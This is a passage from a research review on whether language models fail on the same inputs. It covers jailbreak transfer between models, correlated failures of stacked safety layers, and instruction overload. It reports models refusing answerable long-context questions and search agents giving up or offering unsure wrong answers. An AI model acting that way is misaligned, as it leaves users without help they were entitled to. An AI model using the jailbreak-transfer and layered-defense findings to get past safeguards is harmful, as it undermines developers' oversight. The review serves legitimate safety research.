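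So models can arrive at similar representations of harm even if they don't all use attention. Similar training is a plausible reason, but Bosco and Srinivasan compared finished models from different developers and did not control for training data. Or perhaps any model that learns enough language will learn to distinguish harmful from harmless content.

The study didn't add long documents or similar distractors to the prompts, so it doesn't show that the representations weaken under the same load. A shared representation also doesn't guarantee shared mistakes. In Goel and colleagues' comparison, a Mamba model's answers resembled those of outside transformers less than its sibling transformer's did. The two Olmo models would be good for testing refusals under load, because the hybrid's instruction tuning and preference training used the same final datasets as Olmo 3's. Merrill and colleagues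 say they have not yet looked at what the hybrid design means for safety.

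## Do different models fail on the same inputs?

Average scores can fall in every model family for different reasons. But if two models fail on the same inputs more often than chance and difficulty predict, they probably have something in common. Comparing failures on individual inputs is therefore a better test for a common cause than comparing average scores. Each possible cause would produce a different pattern. If the cause is shared data, two models that learned from the same text should fail on the same inputs. If it is shared safety tuning, replacing the safety examples should change which requests a model refuses. If some inputs are just hard, every model should fail on them.

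Comparing Llama with Qwen can't distinguish between these predictions, because the two models differ in data, safety tuning and pretraining run. A better experiment changes one of these at a time.

### Twins, siblings and strangers

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

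Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models from a public project called DataDecide, three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. Each model has a billion weights. They safety-tuned every base model twice on the same examples, changing only the order, which made 150 models.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets 20 times, and a separate model judged which answers were refusals. A model's failure pattern is the list of how often it failed to refuse each prompt. Two patterns have a high correlation if the same prompts cause the most failures in both models. The overall failure rate doesn't affect the correlation, so if one model failed exactly 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their correlation would still be 1.

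| What two models share, besides safety tuning | Pairs | Average correlation | Range | Prompts that reliably break one model and also the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 75 | 0.984 | 0.966–0.994 | 75.0 percent |
| Data recipe only | 300 | 0.811 | 0.716–0.857 | 60.9 percent |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.456–0.863 | 58.7 percent |

In the last column, a prompt counts as reliably breaking a model if at least 90 percent of the model's answers are not refusals. Even models from the same run share only 75 percent of these prompts, mostly because many prompts are close to the 90 percent cutoff.

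A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run. The order of the three averages was the same for all 25 recipes.

This counts against the idea that models fail on the same inputs because they learned from the same pages. However, the recipes are not very different. Ten of the 25 are versions or mixtures of one collection, DCLM-Baseline. The most unusual recipe keeps only the 3 percent of that collection that a filter rated most educational. Its models had an average correlation of 0.647 with models from other recipes, compared with 0.794 between its own separate runs. The 0.146 difference is almost as large as the effect of a new run, so more distinct datasets might matter more than the average suggests.

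The judge also made mistakes, counting 52.8 percent of answers as failures when an audit with human labels puts the figure at about 27.8 percent. To check whether these mistakes created the gap between runs, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. On those answers, the gap was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The small sample leaves a wide uncertainty range, from 0.036 to 0.294, but all of it is above zero.

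### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty answers per prompt give only a rough estimate of a model's failure rate. A model that fails on a prompt half the time will usually fail between 6 and 14 times in 20 tries, so even two identical models' measured failure rates wouldn't correlate perfectly across prompts.

Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. They split each model's answers into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and calculated the correlation, h, between the two resulting patterns. The reliability of the full set of 20 answers is then

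ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

corrected r = r / √(ρₐ · ρ_b)

In a group of twelve models with the same data recipe, reliability was about 0.945. The raw correlation was 0.930 between models from the same run and 0.767 between models from separate runs. Dividing by the reliability corrects these to 0.984 and about 0.81. The correction raises both figures by the same proportion, so it doesn't create the gap between them.

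### Removing the difficulty of the prompts

Some jailbreaks work on almost any of these models and others on hardly any, which alone makes the patterns similar. To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that each combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. Because requests and templates recur in many combinations, it is possible to estimate the effect of each one separately:

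failure rate = average + effect of the template + effect of the request + remainder

The remainder is the part of the failure rate specific to a particular combination. On these prompts, models from the same run still agreed closely on the remainders, with a correlation of 0.946, but the correlation fell to 0.421 for separate runs on the same data and 0.365 for models that shared neither the run nor the data. The difference in correlation between models from the same run and models from separate runs on the same data was 0.525 for the remainders, compared with 0.210 for the full failure rates.

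The correlations also allow a rough estimate of how much each source contributes to a failure pattern. Suppose each pattern is the sum of independent parts: one common to all 150 models, one from the data recipe, one from the pretraining run and one from the order of the safety examples. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variation due to the parts they have in common, so subtracting one correlation from the next gives the size of each part.

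| Source of the pattern (percent of variation) | All 3,212 prompts | The 1,212 combined prompts | Remainders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all 150 models | 77.9 | 74.1 | 36.5 |
| Data recipe | 3.2 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Pretraining run | 17.3 | 21.0 | 52.5 |
| Order of safety examples | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

All the models share more than three-quarters of the full pattern, but the pretraining run is the largest source of what remains after removing the effects of templates and requests.

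The subtraction can't show that difficulty explains most of the agreement. Chang and colleagues estimated the effects separately for each model, so they also removed any special weakness that a model had to a particular template. And a prompt that looks hard for all 150 models may be hard only for models with this design and this safety tuning. Null models based on difficulty have the same problem.

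### Changing the safety examples

All 150 models learned refusal from the same public safety datasets: WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the safety tuning on three base models after replacing those 110,800 examples with the same number from other public datasets. They left the later preference training unchanged.

For the same base models, the gap between models from the same pretraining run and models from separate runs was 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the original ones. So the importance of the pretraining run doesn't depend on one set of safety data.

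But comparing models across the two sets of safety data gives very different results. The table shows correlations for one data recipe, overall and for each of the two prompt sources.

| What two models share, besides data recipe | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Safety data only | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
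| Pretraining run only | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Across all prompts, changing the safety data altered the pattern of failures more than changing the pretraining run did. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they now limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same later training.

Nearly all of the drop comes from the WildJailbreak test prompts, which resemble the WildJailbreak training examples that the researchers had removed. On the HarmBench prompts, two models from the same run with different safety data were more alike than two from separate runs with the same safety data. Shared safety examples can therefore make models fail on the same inputs, but mainly on inputs similar to those examples. This supports the safety-tuning view more than the comparison of averages did, although it rests on three base models and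 one replacement dataset.

### How often a model fails

The data recipe has much more influence on a model's overall failure rate than on which inputs cause it to fail. It explains 49 percent of the variance in that rate across the 150 models, compared with 32 percent for the pretraining run and 19 percent for the order of the safety examples. A developer's choice of text could therefore change how many jailbreaks work on a model with little effect on which ones work.

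The 49 percent figure is uncertain, with an interval from 12 to 70 percent. When a different model judged the answers, the recipe's share fell to 23 percent and the pretraining run's rose to 49 percent, so it is unclear whether the recipe or the pretraining run matters more for the overall rate.

This also affects how much we can learn about training data from a single model. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes using one model from each, then checked the results against the average of all six models for each recipe. The single-model comparisons ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23 percent of the time.

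### An accident of training

Reusing the same starting weights and data order does not reproduce the failure pattern. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with both unchanged, but tiny differences in the processors' calculations made the weights diverge from the first step. The finished models had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original and with each other, compared with 0.814 for completely separate runs on the same data. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the data order, made no detectable difference.

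So part of a model's failure pattern is an accident of its particular run. Matching failure patterns always picked out the other model from the same run among all 75 runs, and it still worked 98 percent of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases.

A further experiment suggests that much of the difference between runs is in how strongly each prompt registers as something to refuse. Like Son and colleagues in their study of refusals, Chang and colleagues calculated a refusal direction in each model's internal state and measured how far along it each prompt fell. For each prompt, they then changed only this value in one model to match the value in a model from another run. On average, this removed about half of the difference between separate runs and models from the same run. When they assigned the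 values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike.

Larger models show a similar effect on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions both missed, compared with an average of 60 percent on the HELM leaderboard. One of the two is a vision model built on the other's text model.

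### Similar representations, similar failures

If separate runs differ in how they represent a prompt, models with similar representations should fail on similar prompts. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this prediction in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Their measure of similarity uses 10,000 harmless instructions, so it doesn't depend on refusals. For each instruction, they recorded a model's internal state about 80 percent of the way through its layers and found the 100 other instructions with the closest states, its nearest neighbors. Two models are similar if they give the same instructions the same neighbors:

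similarity = neighbor links found in both models / neighbor links found in either model

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbors for every instruction, each instruction has 50 links that appear in both models and 150 that appear in at least one, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Two unrelated sets of neighbors would share about one in 100, for a similarity of 0.005. Rotating or rescaling all of a model's states leaves the neighbors unchanged, so the measure does not depend on how each model arranges its internal numbers.

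Angell and colleagues then gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, ten times each, and scored the answers for harmfulness. Transfer from one model to another was strong if the prompts with the highest average scores on the first were also the ones that got a harmful answer from the second at least once. Twenty models form 380 pairs, counting each direction separately.

None of the highly similar model pairs had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so models can share failures without being similar. Prompts that work on nearly any model would produce this result. Among models with at least 14 billion weights, transfer followed similarity more closely.

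This is only a correlation, and similar models may also have similar data or abilities. To test for a causal effect, Angell and colleagues made each of three student models more similar to a teacher model from another family. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, they also included some of its own refusals. The training data contained none of the teachers' answers to harmful requests.

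Similarity rose in all three pairs. When Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared about 59 of 100 neighbors instead of 44. Transfer also increased in all three pairs, so prompts that strongly affected the student became more likely to affect the teacher.

The experiment is good evidence that harmless training text can make two models' failures more alike. This matters for developers who train on answers from other companies' models, as Olmo 3's developers did with Qwen's. It is less clear that the change in representations caused the effect. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. If training made a student stricter, only the jailbreaks that work on most models would still affect it, which would also raise this measure of transfer. Training a student on a third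 model's answers would help rule this out.

The same relationship is weaker on ordinary questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measured the similarity of 38 models by compressing their answers together, since similar patterns of writing take up less space. On a scale where zero is chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference, with agreement of 0.141 and 0.139 respectively.

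### The same questions with irrelevant text

Unlike these studies, *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) added load to a fixed task. It tested eight models from five developers on up to 500 questions from each of four difficult tests, presenting each question both alone and after about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words. Each model answered every question 20 times in each condition, with reasoning turned off or set to the lowest level available.

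Average accuracy usually changed little, but results on individual questions changed much more. The table shows results in percentage points for six of the models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average size of the change per question | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
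| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Chance alone would produce some change in both directions. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much by repeatedly splitting the answers without extra text into imaginary "before" and "after" groups. They subtracted that amount from the last two columns.

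The random words made some questions easier for a model and others harder, and the effects mostly cancelled out. When GPT-5.4 did worse on an MMLU-Pro question, the most common reason was a new calculation error. A little reasoning before answering greatly reduced these changes in GPT-5.4, but even a lot of reasoning did not eliminate them.

The affected questions were almost entirely different for each model. Across pairs of models, the average correlation between changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Noise pulls such correlations toward zero, but it can't have lowered these much. The upper end of the interval for MMLU-Pro is 0.02, and Spearman's correction would raise that to only 0.08 even if the measurements had a reliability of 0.25.

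The tenth of questions worst affected in each model overlapped between models slightly more than chance predicts. With 500 questions, two models would share about 8 of their 50 worst-affected questions, compared with 5 by chance. Difficulty could explain the small excess, because neither model can get much worse on questions that both failed in the first place.

The changes were more consistent within a single model. Across different kinds of irrelevant text, such as web pages or other questions and answers, the changes in GPT-5.4's answers on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.37. Some of this correlation could come from using the same plain answers as the starting point for every comparison. But the correlation between the effects of 10 and 10,000 tokens of random words was only 0.08, so the shared starting point probably explains only a small part. GPT-5.4 seems to have a set of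 fragile questions that other models don't share.

Irrelevant text that resembles an answer may affect models more uniformly. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama, Qwen and Falcon models a question and a passage that did not answer it. If the question was when Abraham Lincoln was born, the passage might give his son's birth date. The models were supposed to say that the passage had no answer. The study measured how distracting a passage was by how likely a model was to answer anyway.

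These scores were highly correlated across the models, so a passage that distracted one tended to distract the others. Some of this agreement could come from the questions, since a model that already knows a famous answer may give it whatever the passage contains. But a passage with a plausible wrong date would probably also mislead many models, while random words don't suggest any particular wrong answer. Amiraz and colleagues measured responses to one passage at a time, so it is unclear whether many similar distractors together make different models fail on the same questions.

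### Why the results can all be true

The correlation of 0.779 between jailbreak failures and the correlation of 0.00 between changes under irrelevant text are compatible because they measure different things. The jailbreak study compared failure rates on prompts that ranged from very weak to very strong, so differences in prompt strength account for much of the agreement. Zhang and colleagues compared how much each model's performance on each question changed, which removes most of the effect of the question's original difficulty.

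The 0.779 figure is also probably too high for unrelated model families, because all 150 models had the same design and safety examples. With different safety examples, the correlation between separate runs was 0.470, even when the runs shared a data recipe. The models' average correlation with OLMo 2 1B, a separately released model with very similar safety tuning, was 0.636. All of these figures show a lot of agreement, but models could still often fail on different prompts.

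Models can fail for the same reason on different inputs. Suppose a crowded prompt makes every model slightly less reliable, so that each gets its borderline questions wrong. If one model's borderline questions are unrelated to another's, both lose accuracy for the same reason, but their new failures overlap no more than they would by chance.

The lack of overlap between models' failures under random text is stronger evidence against causes tied to particular content, such as a misleading page that both models learned from, than against attention dilution or a general lack of practice with crowded prompts. Either of these general causes could make every model family worse, while each pretraining run determines which questions a model is likely to get wrong.

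The twin study can't confirm this for capacity-exhaustion failures because it never compared the same request with and without added load. Its largest models have only a billion weights, and they all use the same transformer design. Repeating it with larger models would take a lot of computing, since a single pretraining run for a 7-billion-weight model can take about 15,000 hours on one NVIDIA A100 processor. Testing the existing models under overload would take much less. Chang and colleagues have released their weights, so other researchers could give the same 150 models a set of problems with and without distractors and see whether the new failures depend on the data, the pretraining run or the problems.

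## Does scale remove the failure?

If a stronger model handles a crowded prompt that an older one failed on, the failure may be gone, or it may start at a higher load than anyone has tested. It may also take a new form, such as a refusal instead of a wrong answer. "Scale" can mean a larger model, a newer one, or one that reasons for longer before it answers, and these don't all help equally.

If attention dilution is the cause, better models should still fail, but later. The score advantage a relevant token needs grows slowly with the number of competing tokens, so a modest improvement in matching could delay the failure a great deal. Longer reasoning could help by repeating the relevant facts close to the answer, or hurt by adding text that competes with them.

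If training data is the cause, training on crowded prompts should matter more than model size, and gains should be larger on prompts that resemble the training data than on others. The safety-tuning explanation has no implications for accuracy, though new safety training could change how often overloaded models refuse. If some inputs are simply hard, more capable models should fail on fewer of them, extra reasoning should usually help, and the remaining failures should be on tasks that people also find hard.

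### From 500 keywords to 5,000

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models from seven providers to write a business report that included certain exact words, such as "accountability". The number of required words ranged from 10 to 500, with five runs at each level. The table shows the percentage of required words that some of the models included.

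| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

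Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. The strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stay nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then drop. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet decline roughly in a straight line. Weaker models such as Llama 4 Scout fall steeply and then level off at a low percentage.

Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 42 of the required words on average whether the prompt required 100, 250 or 500, so its percentage fell steeply as the list grew. The constant count is probably due to the length of its reports rather than a fixed capacity. Haiku took only 9 to 12 seconds at every level, which suggests that it wrote a report of about the same length each time, and a short report has room for only so many required words.

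Reduced effort may also partly explain the strong models' drop. OpenAI's o4-mini included about 217 words when the prompt required 250 but only 172 when it required 500, and its average response time fell from 436 seconds to 29. If limited capacity were the only cause, the model should still have included about 217 words when 500 were required.

Within a single generation, larger models did better. When asked to include 500 words, GPT-4.1 included 48.9 percent of them, its mini version 27.2 percent and its nano version 16.2 percent. Across generations, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the newer and larger Claude Opus 4, which scored 44.6 percent.

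A year later, this test had become too easy. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* describes a rerun in May 2026 by a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Three of the original models scored about as they had before, but the newest ones included all 500 words. Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits:

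- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.
- Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. It also refused many of the prompts, apparently because an Anthropic safety filter reacted to chance combinations of words.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000. Beyond that, it often spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
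- GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Beyond that, it sometimes stopped partway and explained that it couldn't finish.

The benchmark became easy, but the effect still appears, now starting at roughly ten times the load. This is consistent with both the attention view and the data view. The exact limits are uncertain because GPT-5.5's curve is based on only 92 calls. It's also debatable whether stopping partway is a failure of capacity, since a human writer would probably also object to a business report with 5,000 prescribed words.

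### Harder rules and stricter scores

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 kinds. One example asks for a short, three-paragraph essay on renewable energy that includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind" but has no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. A program checked whether the models followed each rule.

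For each model, Vasileva found the smallest number of rules at which it followed all of them less than half the time. It was 2 for GPT-5.2, 3 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 7 for GPT-5.5. For Claude, it rose from 2 for Sonnet 4.5 to 6 for Opus 4.7. It was 2 for Llama 3.1 with either 70 billion or 405 billion weights, so a nearly sixfold increase in size made no difference to this threshold. The newer GPT and Claude models may also be larger, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their sizes or say what changed in training.

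GPT-5.5 can include thousands of keywords but can't reliably follow seven mixed rules, partly because of the kinds of rules involved. Across all 15 models, the success rate for including required words was 98 percent when that was the only rule and averaged 80 percent over all prompts. For writing an exact number of paragraphs, the rate fell from 100 percent alone to an average of 40 percent. This uneven progress fits the data view fairly well, though some rules are also harder to combine with others.

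When only perfect answers count as successes, the success rate also falls as rules are added, even if the model isn't overloaded, just as agents complete fewer long tasks when every step has to go right. To follow all N independent rules half the time, a model can break each one with a probability of at most about 0.69/N, so ten times as many rules require an error rate ten times lower.

Overload would show up as a lower success rate on each rule. Vasileva found such a decline, and this formula describes the average over all the models with k rules:

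share of rules met = 72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

With eight rules, that is 41 percent. But overload may not explain all of the decline, because some rules make others harder to follow. For example, avoiding the letter "e" is harder if each sentence must also be longer than the last. Vasileva removed impossible combinations but kept the merely awkward ones, and did not test people on them.

Vasileva also concludes that a model's failures on different rules are nearly independent, and that the collapse therefore comes from many separate failures adding up. The averages alone don't show this. If the models met each rule 41 percent of the time and failures were independent, they would meet all eight rules in 0.08 percent of prompts, but they actually do so in 5.7 percent. Most of that gap probably comes from averaging over strong and weak models and over easy and hard rules, the same effect that Eckhardt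 and Lee described for separately written programs.

Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times and counted a success if any answer met every rule. This raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, while independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54, so a model that fails on a prompt once is likely to fail on it again. Planning before writing didn't raise the number of rules that models could handle.

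In an earlier version of the study, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Vasileva also tested ten models that can read images, asking them to pick out objects in a scene that met up to eight conditions. Four of the models lost 17 to 28 points as the number of conditions grew, while the other six levelled off or improved. The models that perceived the scene accurately lost almost nothing. Performance therefore doesn't have to decline with every added rule, at least when one underlying skill makes all the rules easy to check.

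*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) repeated the instruction test in July 2026 with five models. Each had to write short essays under rules such as an exact closing sentence, a word-count range, and words to include or avoid, and an essay counted only if it followed every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 94 percent of essays with 10 rules, 24 percent with 40 and none with 80. At the same rule counts, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 92, 31 and 2 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models were also at or near zero by 80 rules.

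A model can follow nearly every rule and still almost never write a perfect essay, so these results are consistent with Arize's much higher numbers. If the rules were independent and equally hard, Sonnet 5's result with 40 rules would correspond to a 96.5 percent success rate on each rule. At that rate, about nine of its 160 essays with 80 rules should have been perfect, but none were. Its success rate on each rule probably fell too, although the word limit also left less room for the extra required words.

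### Putting a number on capacity

A single number for how much a model can handle would make model generations easier to compare. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, proposes one and measures it for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the test, each instruction is to replace one word with another in meaningless text, so the instructions are equally simple and independent. The data cover 2,958 prompts and 642,430 replacements.

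Kutomanov fitted a formula for the log odds of a correct replacement, log(p / (1 − p)). The log odds are about 18.8 under the easiest conditions, with one rule and few replacements in a short text. Every kind of load lowers them. Doubling the number of rules, for example, lowers them by 0.43, and rules late in the list lower them more than early ones do. Reaching 95 percent accuracy takes log odds of about 5.0, which is 13.8 below the starting value. Kutomanov calculates that 37 to 38 rules produce a drop this large, or 18 to 19 if every word in the text needs replacing.

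Kutomanov calculates the capacity figure by adding up the penalties for every rule's place in the list, even though each replacement uses only one rule. The figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o mini gets 95 percent of replacements right with a list of 37 rules. In the same fitted formula, the length of the list and the place of the 37th rule together use up only about 2.8 of the available 13.8, so under the easiest conditions GPT-4o mini would still apply that rule correctly almost every time. The figure could be useful for comparing models, but it isn't the point at which GPT-4o mini breaks down.

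GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text in about a third of its answers, for instance by skipping lines or stopping early. The odds of this rose about elevenfold with each doubling of the text's length, but didn't depend on the number of rules when the length and the share of words to replace were the same. So even one model on one simple task seems to have at least two separate limits. Kutomanov warns that larger models may behave quite differently.

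### Size, memory and attention

Larger models remember more, but they aren't necessarily as good at ignoring things. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis, Park and colleagues gave psychological tests to a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. All six could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven. Repeating 15 digits in reverse was harder, and accuracy depended strongly on size. Llama's accuracy rose from 18 percent with 8 billion weights to 83 percent with 70 billion, and Qwen's rose from zero to 51 percent. Across the six models, size and average memory score correlated at 0.82.

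To test attention, de Langis and colleagues used the flanker task, in which the model must respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the others. When the outer letters called for the opposite response, accuracy fell to 40 to 60 percent, about chance. People score 93 to 96 percent. The strings are only a few letters long, so the models can't have failed because they ran out of memory. They also handled conflicting information poorly in the Stroop task, though mainly in long lists.

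Reasoning before answering nearly solved the flanker task. A Llama model trained to reason scored 91 percent on conflicting strings, while the ordinary version scored 47 percent. Reasoning didn't help that model with card sorting, where the player must work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Healthy adults sort about 77 percent of the cards correctly. The ordinary small Llama sorted 28 to 33 percent correctly, depending on the instructions, and the reasoning version sorted 14 to 30 percent.

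Size helped somewhat with card sorting when the prompt explained a good strategy. The larger Llama got half the cards right, compared with 28 percent for the smaller one. De Langis and colleagues ran the larger models in a compressed form to save computer memory, which could have hidden part of their advantage. The study shows that a large memory isn't enough, but it tested only six older models, so it can't rule out that attention sometimes improves with size.

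### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one, the model must say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The prompt also contains up to five irrelevant statements about probability, but the answer is always two.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 as its reasoning budget grew. With irrelevant code in place of the probability statements, it fell to about 80 percent. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the probability statements, and with the code it improved as its budget grew. But when a question resembled a famous paradox, o3 tended to treat it as a hard problem, and it did better when extra distractors made the paradox less recognizable.

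Gema and colleagues also let the models choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With five distractors, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 to 30 percent as its reasoning got longer. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because a model that is already confused may reason for longer. R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both settings, so the evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is much stronger for Claude.

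The same models stayed accurate with long reasoning on GSM-IC, an older benchmark of math problems with distractors. But new distractors could still make a leading model miscount two pieces of fruit. Since people find that question easy, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that only hard inputs cause failures.

A later test by Lee and colleagues suggests that the problem persisted into 2026. They also sorted five answers to each question by length. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with better results on some benchmarks and worse results on others. With distractors that resembled the question, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model they tested. The distractors also made the models write more. But the researchers didn't set the reasoning budget, so this test, too, can't show whether longer reasoning caused the lower accuracy.

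Reasoning can still make models more robust, as it did on the flanker task and for GPT-5.4 when the prompt contained random words. The difference may be that random words give a model nothing to reason about, while a model can keep working on a plausible but irrelevant calculation.

### Half a million tokens, and giving up

Eliav also tested how well models find facts in long texts. The texts describe up to 8,779 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, all in the same style, and each question asks for one fact about one of them. Up to about 64,000 tokens, all five models answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly. At the longest setting, nominally 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash still scored between 93 and 100 percent, depending on the layout of the text. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67 and 87 percent.

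These scores are high for such long texts, but they don't show that similar material no longer matters, because every item has a unique name that makes it easy to look up. The earlier Gemini 3 Flash did far worse on Gollapudi and colleagues' largest document collection, which contained many near misses. The two models weren't run on the same test, so we can't tell how much of the difference is progress. Google and Anthropic have also released stronger models since July 2026, so Eliav's scores don't show the best that models could do at the end of the year.

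Long texts also changed how the models failed. When a question contained a false statement, such as the wrong diameter for a star, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15 percent of the time with 2,000 tokens of text and 79 percent with 512,000. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from zero to 90 percent by 128,000 tokens. The models rarely agreed with the false statement and never invented facts missing from the text. Declining is safer than making something up, but the text contained the correct answer. The refusals also have little to do with safety tuning, since the diameter of an imaginary star is harmless.

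Agents that search the web give up in a similar way. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, GLM-4.7 gave up or offered a wrong answer it was unsure of in 58 percent of its searches, and Qwen3.5 did so in 53 percent. This often happened long before the context was full, and sometimes on questions that the same model usually answered correctly.

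Telling the models to keep searching lowered both figures by only 0.4 points. Keeping old material out of the context helped more. When Qwen3.5 passed parts of the search to helper agents that returned only short summaries, its accuracy rose from 35 to 54 percent. However, it also made 57 searches and page visits per question instead of 22, so some of the gain may come from searching longer.

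## What shared failures do to layered defenses

A model can lose track of a crowded prompt, so it seems sensible to have a second model check its work. Developers often stack several safeguards, such as a filter on the prompt, the model's own refusals, and a guard model that checks the reply, an approach called defense in depth. Harm gets through only if every layer fails on the same input, and developers hope each layer will catch what the others miss.

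Stacking safeguards reduces risk much less when they tend to fail on the same occasions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, that rises to 10 percent of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection.

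### The joint failure formula

For two layers, the outcome depends on how often each one fails, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their failures on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the covariance of two layers with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ is P(both fail) − p₁p₂. Their correlation is this covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

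When both layers fail 10 percent of the time, p₁p₂ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both fail | Share of the first layer's failures that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.1 | 1.9 percent | 81 percent |
| 0.5 | 5.5 percent | 45 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 0 percent |

Positive correlation between the layers' failures therefore reduces the benefit of a second layer but doesn't eliminate it. At a correlation of 0.5, joint failures are five and a half times as common as they would be if the layers failed independently, but the second layer still stops nearly half of the failures that get past the first.

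Correlation between failures matters more when the layers are reliable. Two independent layers that each fail one time in a thousand would fail together one time in a million. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, they fail together about one time in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often.

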